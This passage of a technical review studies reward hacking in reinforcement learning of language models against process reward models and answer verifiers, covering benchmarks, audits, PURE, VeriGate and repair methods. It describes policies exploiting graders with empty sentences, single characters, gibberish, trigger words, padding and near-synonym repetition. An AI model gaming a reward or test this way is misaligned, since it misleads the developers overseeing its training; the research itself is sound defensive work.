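### What the accuracy benchmarks measure

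In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had twelve open models solve maths problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Experts then marked the first wrong step in each solution. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three experts agreed, which removed about 30% and left 3,400.

Several choices that make the labels reliable also remove what a policy would exploit. Steps after the first error don't count, so Qwen's PRM would get full marks for the flamingo trace even though it scores the wrong answer 1.000. A language model redrew the step boundaries to make steps similar in size, so the benchmark can't detect exploits that split or merge steps. The traces are ordinary attempts at the problems, with no empty sentences or strings of emoji. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, yet it gave the maximum reward to a policy that wrote only one empty sentence.

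PRMBench covers more kinds of error. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built it mostly by using GPT-4o to insert specific faults into correct solutions. It has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels in nine categories, including redundancy, circular reasoning and missing conditions. Some PRMs tested on it approve almost everything. One of RLHFlow's recognises 95% of correct steps but only 13% of wrong ones.

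The redundancy category resembles a test for padding exploits but doesn't rank PRMs by how easily padding raises their scores. In *EST-PRM*, added steps inflated the scores of more than twice as many traces with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as with Math-Shepherd, even though Qwen's PRM does better on the redundancy category (49.0 against 44.0).

Song and colleagues also found almost no relation between seven PRMs' benchmark scores and their success at picking the best of eight answers (a rank correlation of −0.05). They see this as a sign that the PRMs are open to reward hacking, but the evidence is weak because the accuracies all lie between 72.7% and 75.1%, where small random differences could change the order. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for general reward models, warns more directly that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and that its scores are a better guide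 to best-of-N selection than to training with PPO.

### A better classifier that failed in training

The clearest case of accuracy being misleading comes from outcome verifiers, which compare a final answer with a known one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) began with rule-based checkers, which almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of right ones. To recover those, they had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. They used both the original model and a copy fine-tuned for the task.

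They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on each version. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o supplied a reference reward on 1,000 training problems. The table also includes xVerify-3B, a verifier from another group. Among answers that the rules had rejected, precision is the share of those the verifier accepts that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that it accepts.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Result in training |
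|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | No hacking observed |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Hacking after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | Reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference |

Fine-tuning improved the verifier's precision and recall, but after about 450 iterations the training reward diverged abruptly from GPT-4o's reference reward, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long runs of gibberish. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when trained with the less accurate original verifier and 55.0% with the rules alone.

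xVerify-3B was the most accurate of the three verifiers and resisted exploitation well, so accuracy doesn't make a verifier easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues think it helped that xVerify-3B gives a verdict directly. The other two write out their reasoning first, which a strange answer can disrupt. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the more accurate verifier also led to less hacking. It agreed with the reference panel 92% of the time, compared with 76–82% for the other.

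Static attack rates didn't reliably predict exploitation either. The original verifier accepted gibberish twice as often as its fine-tuned copy, but only the policy trained against the copy learned to write it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original. Lyu and colleagues retested both verifiers with three training runs each. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one, so chance may partly explain why Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation of the original.

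These results matched the verifiers' exposure, which takes into account how often the starting policy writes the junk as well as how often the verifier accepts it. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one type of junk with a rule and predicted which type the policy would exploit instead. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs, while those based on the acceptance rate alone were correct in none.

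### An audit against an exact reward

Arunkumar and colleagues could measure a verifier's errors against an exact oracle for access-control decisions, whereas Huang and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4o as their reference. A policy gate applies an ordered list of rules to decide whether to allow or block an action, such as an AI agent sending an email. Each situation has ten features, including the user's role, the target domain and any earlier violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

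The language model sees the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are, and it is a minimal sufficient reason if no feature can be dropped from it. Let $E$ be the features that the explanation cites, and $R$ all the features that appear in any minimal sufficient reason $m$. Then

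$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

The exact reward $r^*$ is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from a trained policy cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8, and with full recall its reward is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

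Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this reward in seven ways:

- The outcome-only verifier checks the decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier asks how far the cited features guarantee the decision, without penalising unnecessary ones.
- The recall-only verifier leaves out precision.
- The noisy verifier randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited.
- The coarse verifier can't tell similar features apart.
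- The stale verifier lacks one of the gate's rules.
- The language-model judge, a Claude Haiku model, reads the explanation and lists the features it cites, after which the exact formula sets the reward.

Before training, the audit gave each verifier texts of known quality, from accurate explanations to ones that cited every feature or none. It took pairs in which text $a$ deserved a higher reward than text $b$, and measured the selection error of the verifier $V$:

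$$s = P\big(V(b) > V(a)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(V(b) = V(a)\big)$$

The second quantity is the signed gap, the average of $V - r^*$. A verifier is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if its gap is negative.

Suppose three texts have true rewards of 1.0, 0.55 and 0, and a verifier gives them 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. It ties one of the three pairs and orders the other two correctly. A tie counts as half an error, so its selection error is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Its signed gap is +0.28. A second verifier that subtracts 0.3 from every true reward has a signed gap of −0.30 but no selection error. This constant offset would do no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward.

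### Four patterns in training

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each verifier for 150 updates. They also scored every explanation with the exact reward, but did not use those scores for training in these runs. The exact reward started at 0.731 on gates held out from training, and two runs trained directly on it raised it to an average of 0.871. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

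| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Updates with a learning signal | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 82, 99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 13 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 150 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 150, 150 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 150 | 0.641 |
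| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 134, 146 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 141, 138 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 124 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led to padding. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the held-out gates while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite almost every feature, because extra features can't make a set less sufficient. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but the explanations shrank from 65 words to 57, so a tester tracking only length would have missed the exploit.

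The outcome-only verifier starved the policy of a learning signal, as described earlier.

The policy still received an update every time, but noise made the updates less useful. Flipping each of ten features with a probability of 15% corrupts about 80% of explanations, since $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$. The policy improved at 5% noise but ended below its starting point at 15% and 30%. The optimiser also affected the outcome, as an earlier run with 15% noise and no limit on gradient size collapsed to a true reward of 0.083.

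The stale verifier, the coarse verifier and the judge did little or no harm. The stale verifier scored explanations far too low but ranked them almost correctly. One of the two coarse runs finished 0.065 below the exact-reward average, just outside the 0.05 margin the researchers had set for "harmless".

The judge scored the starting policy's explanations too high, giving an average of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731. This looked dangerous, but the audit found few ranking errors, and the policy finished at 0.865, level with the exact-reward runs. However, this is one run, and the judge only listed the cited features, while a program with access to the true reasons did the rest of the scoring. A judge or PRM that decides whether a step deserves credit can go wrong in many more ways.

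The signed gap also depends on the texts in the audit. The judge was optimistic on the policy's own explanations but pessimistic on the audit's. A PRM audit should therefore include traces from the policy that will be trained with that PRM.

The policy ended up better than it started with every verifier whose selection error was 0.09 or lower, and worse with every verifier at 0.19 or higher. No verifier fell between those values, so the audit doesn't give an exact cutoff.

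### How far the prediction carries

Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true reward lost relative to the exact-reward runs:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

Here $u$ is the share of updates with a learning signal, which a short pilot run can estimate. The slope $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.204. But the formula was fitted after these runs, so the close match isn't a successful prediction.

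They conclude that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error that reaches the updates. Leaving out $u$ and fitting the same 13 runs on selection error alone reverses the difference, with slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The recall-only verifier and the one with 15% noise had almost identical selection errors and did similar damage (0.179, against 0.193 and 0.223). The optimistic verifier looks worse in the formula because only half of its updates carried a signal.

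A second implementation gave stronger support for the asymmetry. Arunkumar and colleagues recorded their predictions, then rewrote the training code and repeated the experiment with different models and settings. The drop was 0.122 with the recall-only verifier and 0.018 with 15% noise. The ratio between the two slopes was 3.2, but its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

The direction of the effect and the broad ordering of the verifiers carried over. The sufficiency verifier again did damage in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. It did more damage than the stale verifier in every configuration where the two were compared, and the stale and coarse verifiers remained nearly harmless.

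The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones, with the smallest value on the weakest starting policy. On a set of easy real-world access rules, no verifier did measurable damage. In the first comparison, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.389 for the outcome-only one. The actual losses were 0.084 and 0.033, so the formula also got their order wrong. The researchers tested several technical explanations for the smaller losses, and none accounted for them.

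An audit like this can therefore identify suspect verifiers, but developers can't yet use it to predict how much accuracy a training run would lose. Even without an exact reward for mathematical prose, someone auditing a PRM can build pairs whose correct order is indisputable, such as a complete correct solution and an empty opening sentence. With the minimum rule, Qwen's PRM would misorder or tie many such pairs, because the empty sentence scored 1.0. The audit would have caught that exploit, but only if the tester had thought to include the sentence.

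### Random errors and systematic errors

Researchers seem to disagree about how much verifier error a training run can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. In the main experiment, they grouped answers to the same problem and reversed every test result in some of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final reward stayed within one percentage point of the reward from training without noise. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval with 20% of groups reversed includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

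The arithmetic of GRPO explains this tolerance. Reversing a group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which changes the sign of every advantage $A$ in the group. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the average update is 60% of its normal size and still points in the right direction. This slows learning but doesn't push the policy towards anything new.

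Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, agree that moderate random noise only delays training. They focus on systematic error, which depends on what the policy writes. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers with an exact verifier, then added faults to the verifier. When it accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the policy put that word at the start of mostly correct solutions and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy began to write imitation Python code with an invented number as its output, and accuracy collapsed to almost zero.

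A small calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a verifier makes a random mistake on 20% of answers. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, and the policy can't change those averages by writing differently. Now suppose the verifier's only fault is accepting any answer that contains a certain word, and that 1% of wrong answers contain it. Its error rate is much lower, but a wrong answer with the word earns as much as a right one. If adding the word is easier than solving the problem, the policy will use it more often, and the error rate will climb.

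The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of exploitability. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any answer close enough to the correct one, above or below. Training reached a plateau. They then removed half the accepted range, leaving only answers on one side. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, perhaps because the policy learned from the one-sided reward to overshoot or undershoot.

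Systematic rejection of correct answers was less harmful. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, because one policy switched to Chinese and the other got past the language detector.

Egashira and colleagues propose two better predictors: how often the starting policy already writes the text that triggers the fault, and the "conditional advantage", which is the average true advantage of the answers containing that text. The conditional advantage is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others to the same problem. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. A tester can estimate both predictors before training by sampling the starting policy and checking its answers.

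The role of frequency is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' exposure rule and with *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On both datasets in that paper's testbed, policies learned to exploit a judge's planted preferences for certain words and for self-praise. Two other combinations of bias and dataset produced no hacking, possibly because the policies rarely wrote in the favoured way. Conditional advantage also accounts for how much harm the exploit does once the policy adopts it, which exposure leaves out.

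For PRMs, the results on systematic errors matter more. A frozen PRM gives the same trace essentially the same score every time, so a blind spot can be exploited throughout training. Plesner and colleagues drew fresh noise each time a problem came up, which they say doesn't model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the unit tests with language-model judges, the results depended heavily on the judge. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best validation reward of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 0.704, and the judge's scores kept rising while the true reward fell. Each of these results comes from a single run.

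Random errors can also add up in a PRM because it scores many steps. If each sound step has a 5% chance of an undeserved low score, independently of the others, then a correct ten-step trace has a 40% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). Under the minimum rule, one such score is enough to lower the reward for the whole trace. A tolerance of 20% for errors in whole answers therefore doesn't mean that a PRM can get 20% of steps wrong.

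### Fuzzing the verifier's code

Some verifier faults are ordinary software bugs, and a tester can look for them without sampling from a policy. One way is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed verifiers for maths answers, tool calls and code. Ray ran each input through the verifier and a stricter version of it. Any input that only the original accepted was a possible exploit.

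A maths checker with planted bugs accepted 83% of wrong answers, mostly because it took the first number in the text as the answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance brought it to zero on the same cases. A simple search over a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. Ray also tested an existing open-source checker, Math-Verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but didn't properly state it as the final answer.

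A validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but it failed to parse any of them, so the perfect score doesn't show that it can detect bad inputs. This result counts as INCONCLUSIVE, as does the one from the faulty Skywork score reader.

Ray's tests are small, and no language model was trained on the faulty verifiers. For a PRM, fuzzing is best suited to the surrounding code, such as the step splitter and the score reader. For example, it can show that an unusual line break changes the number of steps. Fuzzing can show that the PRM is wrong to approve a step only if the tester already has a more reliable verdict on that step.

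## What does a FAIL show, and can the fault be repaired?

A confirmed FAIL proves that the tested combination of PRM, prompt format, score reader and aggregation rule has at least one exploit. Anyone can verify this by scoring the trace again. But the fault may lie partly outside the PRM, another policy may never find the exploit, and the harm may be small. Five checks help settle these points.

| Check | What it means if the FAIL disappears |
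|---|---|
| Have people re-mark the answers that the PRM accepted and the reference rejected | The reference reward was wrong |
| Recompute the verdict at several thresholds | The exploit may be too small to matter |
| Try another aggregation rule | The rule is part of the fault |
| Repeat the run with other seeds and another policy | The exploit depends on what a policy happens to write |
| Train with the same code on the answer check (here the FAIL "disappears" if training goes well) | The code and settings are probably sound, so the PRM's reward is the likelier cause |

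Whether a PRM fails can depend on both the threshold and the aggregation rule. Shihab and Afrin repeated their search for padding exploits on 82 problems from MATH-500, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With the mean, they found 41 exploits, and the largest gain was 0.232. With the minimum, they still found 19, but the largest gain was only 0.020. The PRM therefore fails under both rules at a threshold of zero, but only under the mean at 0.05.

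In a static probe, the tester can apply a new rule to the stored step scores. A closed-loop probe needs a new run, because the policy would have written different text under a different rule. The result of a closed-loop probe can also depend on the seed. When Lyu and colleagues retrained a policy against the same answer verifier three times, it exploited the verifier in only one of the three runs.

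Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, ran the last check in the table. They used their code to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer checks as the only reward, and the model averaged 48.3% on five benchmarks, close to the 48.0% another group had reached with a similar set-up. A bug in the basic training code is therefore unlikely to explain the collapses they saw when they switched to a PRM.

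### Summed and minimum future rewards

Those collapses had more to do with credit assignment, which is the rule for deciding how much each step contributed to the result. The usual rule credits a step with its own reward plus all later ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount $\gamma$ can make distant rewards count for less, but it is 1 in what follows. Cheng and colleagues propose a method called PURE, which replaces the sum with a minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, then

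$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The table applies both rules to an invented four-step trace. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it considers wrong.

| Step | Content | PRM score | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States a plan | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Names a useful identity | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
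| 3 | Calculates, with an error | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Gives a wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Leaving aside comparisons with other traces, using the sum of the step scores as the reward makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. One policy trained this way answered a trigonometry question with seven steps of advice and never put in a number. Using the minimum makes every step up to the error less likely, as an answer check would.

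In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation so that the rest of the training code can stay the same. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, and then sums as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

At their setting of $T = 0.1$, the four credits in the example become −0.48, −0.48, −0.48 and −0.04, close to those the exact rule gives.

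For the experiment, they trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 39.5% | |
| PRM, summed | About 30% at step 80 | Collapse at step 25 |
| PRM, minimum | 49.3% | Stable for over 200 steps, hacking at step 270 |
| Answer check alone | 48.3% | Stable |
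| PRM, minimum, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | Stable |

The PRM was the same throughout, so it can't be the only cause of the early collapse. With answer checks added on a tenth of the problems, the summed version still collapsed at step 25. The collapse may not have been hacking from the start, however. In *Logs of PURE*, the group's training records, the summed run changes drastically at about step 30, but a rise in total reward from hacking appears only in the entry for step 300. Unstable training could account for part of the earlier drop.

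Using the minimum delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually produced replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's design, which scores each step from the preceding text, so the scores can't reflect that nothing will follow. Using the minimum also encourages a policy to stop early, as in the runs by Gadetsky and colleagues. In the four-step example, stopping after step 2 would raise the lowest score from −0.5 to 0.8. A closed-loop probe with a limit of 200 updates would have missed this exploit.

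The 49.3% accuracy in the table comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, and choosing that checkpoint requires checked answers. Adding answer checks raises accuracy from 48.3% to 53.3%, but 4.5 of those 5.0 points come from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems.

### Faults in the baseline and the answer check

A policy can also exploit a part of the training algorithm that has nothing to do with the PRM. PURE compares each response with the others in its group by subtracting a baseline. In one version, the algorithm subtracted the other responses' average step reward once for every step. Suppose one response has a single step worth 0.8 and another has four steps worth 0.2 each. Their totals are equal, but the credit for their first steps is not:

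$$0.8 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 - 4 \times 0.8 = -2.4$$

The policy learned to avoid double line breaks, so that its whole solution counted as one step. Computing the baseline over tokens removed the bias. A tester who blamed the PRM and retrained it would not have fixed the cause.

In another run, the answer check contributed to the collapse. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answer checks plus PRM scores at double weight. Until step 360, the checker marked no highly repetitive responses correct. At step 361 it began marking long, repetitive ones correct, and by step 365 rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving these responses no reward barely helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

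This is why re-marking the reference labels comes first. A probe that used the same checker as its reference would have counted those repetitive responses as successes, although people reading the outputs would have seen the problem at once.

### Linking step rewards to the final result

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, a different group from the one that built Qwen's PRM, changed both what the reward model learns and how it rewards steps. Their method is called Conditional Reward Modeling. Let $h(t)$ be the probability that a solution goes wrong at step $t$, given that every earlier step was sound. The probability that it is still sound after the last step $T$ is

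$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

and each step earns $r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$, so the rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. For four steps with error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11, −0.92 and −0.22. Their sum is −1.30, which matches $S(T) = 0.27$. No reward is ever positive, so extra steps at the end can't raise the total. The reward model learns to make $S(T)$ high when the final answer is right and low when it is wrong. It also learns to locate the first error.

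To test for hacking, Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on Math-Shepherd's data and used each to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without answer checks. With an ordinary PRM, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became long and repetitive. Accuracy didn't collapse under the conditional rewards, and the policy trained with them scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.0% for PURE. On AIME 2024 it scored 43.3% against PURE's 26.6%, a difference of five problems out of 30.

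These results are encouraging for a reward that needs no answers during the run, but they don't show which change made the difference. The formula can't be enough by itself, because the sum of the conditional rewards is the logarithm of a product, and the product of Qwen's step scores seriously harmed a smaller policy in *VeriGate*. Testing an ordinary PRM whose scores pass through the same logarithm would help separate the effect of the formula from that of the new training labels.

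Empty replies could also be a problem here. A sentence that makes no claims contains nothing wrong, so its reward could be close to zero, the highest possible. Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a collapse, but the formula doesn't rule it out for another policy or a longer run.

### Step scores only where every answer fails

*VeriGate* leaves the PRM unchanged but limits when its faults can affect training. If a group of answers to one problem contains both right and wrong ones, the answer check alone sets the reward. The algorithm uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong and the answer check therefore gives no learning signal. It credits each step with the sum of that step's score and all later scores, then normalises these sums across the group.

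An ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy separates the gate from the formula:

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of PRM scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Summed future scores | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Summed future scores, with the gate (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

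Most of the repair comes from the gate, which brings even the harmful product reward back to the level of the answer check on GSM8K and MATH-500. In the ungated rows, the sum did far less damage than the product, which fits poorly with the view that summation is the main cause of hacking. The PRM, policy and normalisation all differ from those in PURE, so a tester shouldn't expect either formula to be safe in general.

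The more direct evidence on hacking comes from problems that the policy still couldn't solve after ordinary training. On these problems, fewer wrong answers got high PRM scores under VeriGate than under the product reward, across a wide range of cutoffs.

*VeriGate* also argues mathematically that if a writing habit changes every summed score $c$ in a group to $ac + b$, with $a > 0$, normalisation removes the change and the policy gains nothing. This is true, but only for habits that affect every response alike. An exploit usually starts in a few responses, which still gain an advantage over the rest. Ordinary GRPO has the same invariance for whole-trace scores, and this didn't prevent the damage from the product reward.

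The protection is weakest on hard problems. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in the harder DAPO-MATH set. The PRM would therefore control most of the groups on the harder set, where it is also less reliable and gives many correct solutions low scores. The gate also needs a known answer to every problem, so it can't help a developer who wants a PRM for problems without known answers.

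### Retraining the verifier on harder errors

Another approach is to repair the PRM itself. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train it against a generator meant to turn correct steps into wrong ones. The generator earns +1 if the PRM accepts its wrong step, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and train alternately, for five updates at a time. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution.

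With the resulting PRM as the GRPO reward, Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH-500, compared with 80.0% when trained on final answers and 83.0% with the strongest rival PRM. These are good results, but final accuracies don't show whether the policy had begun to exploit the PRM without the proxy and reference curves from the same run.

The generator's reward also limits what the PRM can learn. A filler sentence or an empty opening contains no error, so the generator would lose a point for writing one. The game therefore never trains the PRM against two of the exploits that policies have found. Juneja and colleagues found that the PRM also often missed real errors in which a theorem was applied without its conditions being met, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate.

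Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, start from a different cause. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, so a PRM that learns to label steps one at a time tends to approve too many. Their method, PRISM, retrains Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on pairs of steps that follow the same text, one right and one wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

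Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss is large when the wrong step scores higher. The method gets more pairs without new labels by treating a later step from the same solution as the wrong step. That step may be true, but it comes too early. This increases the data from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. Training begins with pairs the PRM already separates well and moves on to harder ones.

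On PRMBench, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepts from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps that it rejects from 4.27% to 12.69%. The trade-off between the two errors was better across a range of cutoffs, so PRISM isn't just a stricter cutoff. But the PRM still accepts nearly half of all wrong steps, which leaves a policy many errors to exploit.

Agrawal and colleagues consider the extra rejections a minor problem. They prove that in best-of-N selection, false acceptances limit the accuracy that more samples can reach, while false rejections only slow the approach to perfect accuracy. But their proof covers judgments of whole answers, whereas a PRM judges each step, so its errors accumulate. If errors on different steps are independent, the extra rejections raise the chance that a correct ten-step solution has at least one step rejected from 35% to 74%.

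Training a policy on the repaired PRM is a stricter test. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K with the repaired PRM and 31.2% with the original. On MATH-500 it reached 15.8% with the repaired PRM and 14.2% with the original, and on OlympiadBench the repaired PRM did slightly worse. *VeriGate* reports the same figures for the original PRM, and 71.1% on GSM8K when the policy is trained on the answer check. The repair therefore closed about 11 points of a 40-point gap on GSM8K, and its improvement on PRMBench would have been a poor indicator of how much of the problem remained.

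### Repairing the padding exploit

Shihab and Afrin used 60 LoRA updates to train Qwen's PRM to give lower scores to the exploits their search had found. A new search then found one exploit, down from 44 in the original search, and the largest gain fell from 0.294 to 0.0012. In a separate check, the repaired PRM also ranked all 58 correct traces above their corrupted versions.

That comparison is unpaired, because the searches before and after the repair weren't matched. It also counts edits rather than problems, and the 44 exploits came from only 18 of the 107 problems. Shihab and Afrin therefore ran a paired experiment with measures they had fixed in advance. They collected 20 exploits from 53 problems for the repair and attacked 54 other problems before and after it, with the same budget and the same two attack seeds. The new loss trained the PRM to score the correct trace above the exploit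 by a margin and penalised changes to the scores of clean traces.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 8 of 54 (0.148) | 2 to 4 of 54 (0.037 to 0.074) |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |
| 95th percentile of the gain | 0.146 | At most 0.034 |
| Chance of ranking a correct trace above a corrupted one | 0.884 | 0.915 to 0.935 |
| Brier score (squared error, lower is better) | 0.342 | 0.365 to 0.385 |

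The paired result is less impressive but easier to trust. The repair made exploits rarer and reduced the gain from most of them, but the worst one kept between 53% and 64% of its original gain. That remaining gain matters more for training than the average does, because a policy that finds the exploit will use it more often.

The two experiments also used different repair losses, so the matched design may not explain the whole gap between their results. An intermediate test, which used the original loss but separate problems for repair and attack, also suggests this, because the new search again found only one exploit.

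The higher Brier score also matters in practice, because the repaired PRM gave higher scores to both correct and corrupted traces. Anyone who accepts traces above a fixed cutoff would have to set the cutoff again before comparing the two versions.

Shihab and Afrin also tested whether the repair depended on their search method. Training on exploits from a random search, from an exhaustive search or from only the strongest attacks brought the rate down to 2 of 54 in each case. Training on clean traces alone changed nothing. Any reasonable set of padding exploits seems enough to train the PRM against that kind of padding.

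### A PASS after repair

The new attacks used fresh seeds and, in the paired experiment, problems that weren't used in the repair, but the edits came from the same templates. All 20 exploits in the repair set were also of one type, fluent sentences that only appear to check the work. The PRM may have learned to give low scores to padding in general or only to the wording of those sentences, and attacking it again with the same templates can't show which.

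Shihab and Afrin tried to test whether the repair also works on edits left out of the repair data. They first reworded the edits, but the new wordings fooled the unrepaired PRM on only 2 of the 54 problems, which left almost nothing for the repair to improve. In another test they withheld a whole type of edit from the repair, but every exploit they had found belonged to that type, so no repair data remained.

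Training does not confine a policy to the tester's wording. PURE's policy switched to near-synonyms after the researchers blocked plain repetition. A search over fixed templates misses this kind of change.

A PASS from the same probe is much weaker evidence that a PRM is sound after a repair than before one. Suppose a PRM has six weaknesses and the probe can find two of them. The first run gives a FAIL, which is a useful warning about the PRM as a whole. If the developer then trains the PRM to fix those two weaknesses, the next run gives a PASS, although four remain. The PRM would also have passed if none remained, so the PASS gives no information about the other four.

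Repeating the search after the repair confirms that the repair worked on the edits it targeted. On MATH-500, the search found 41 exploits before the repair and none afterwards, so a developer can reasonably treat those edits as fixed for that search. To learn about other weaknesses, the tester needs attacks that the repair team never saw, ideally including a policy trained on the repaired scores. Shihab and Afrin didn't train one, so we don't know whether a policy would find a new kind of padding or a different exploit.

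## What does a PASS establish, in logic and in statistics?

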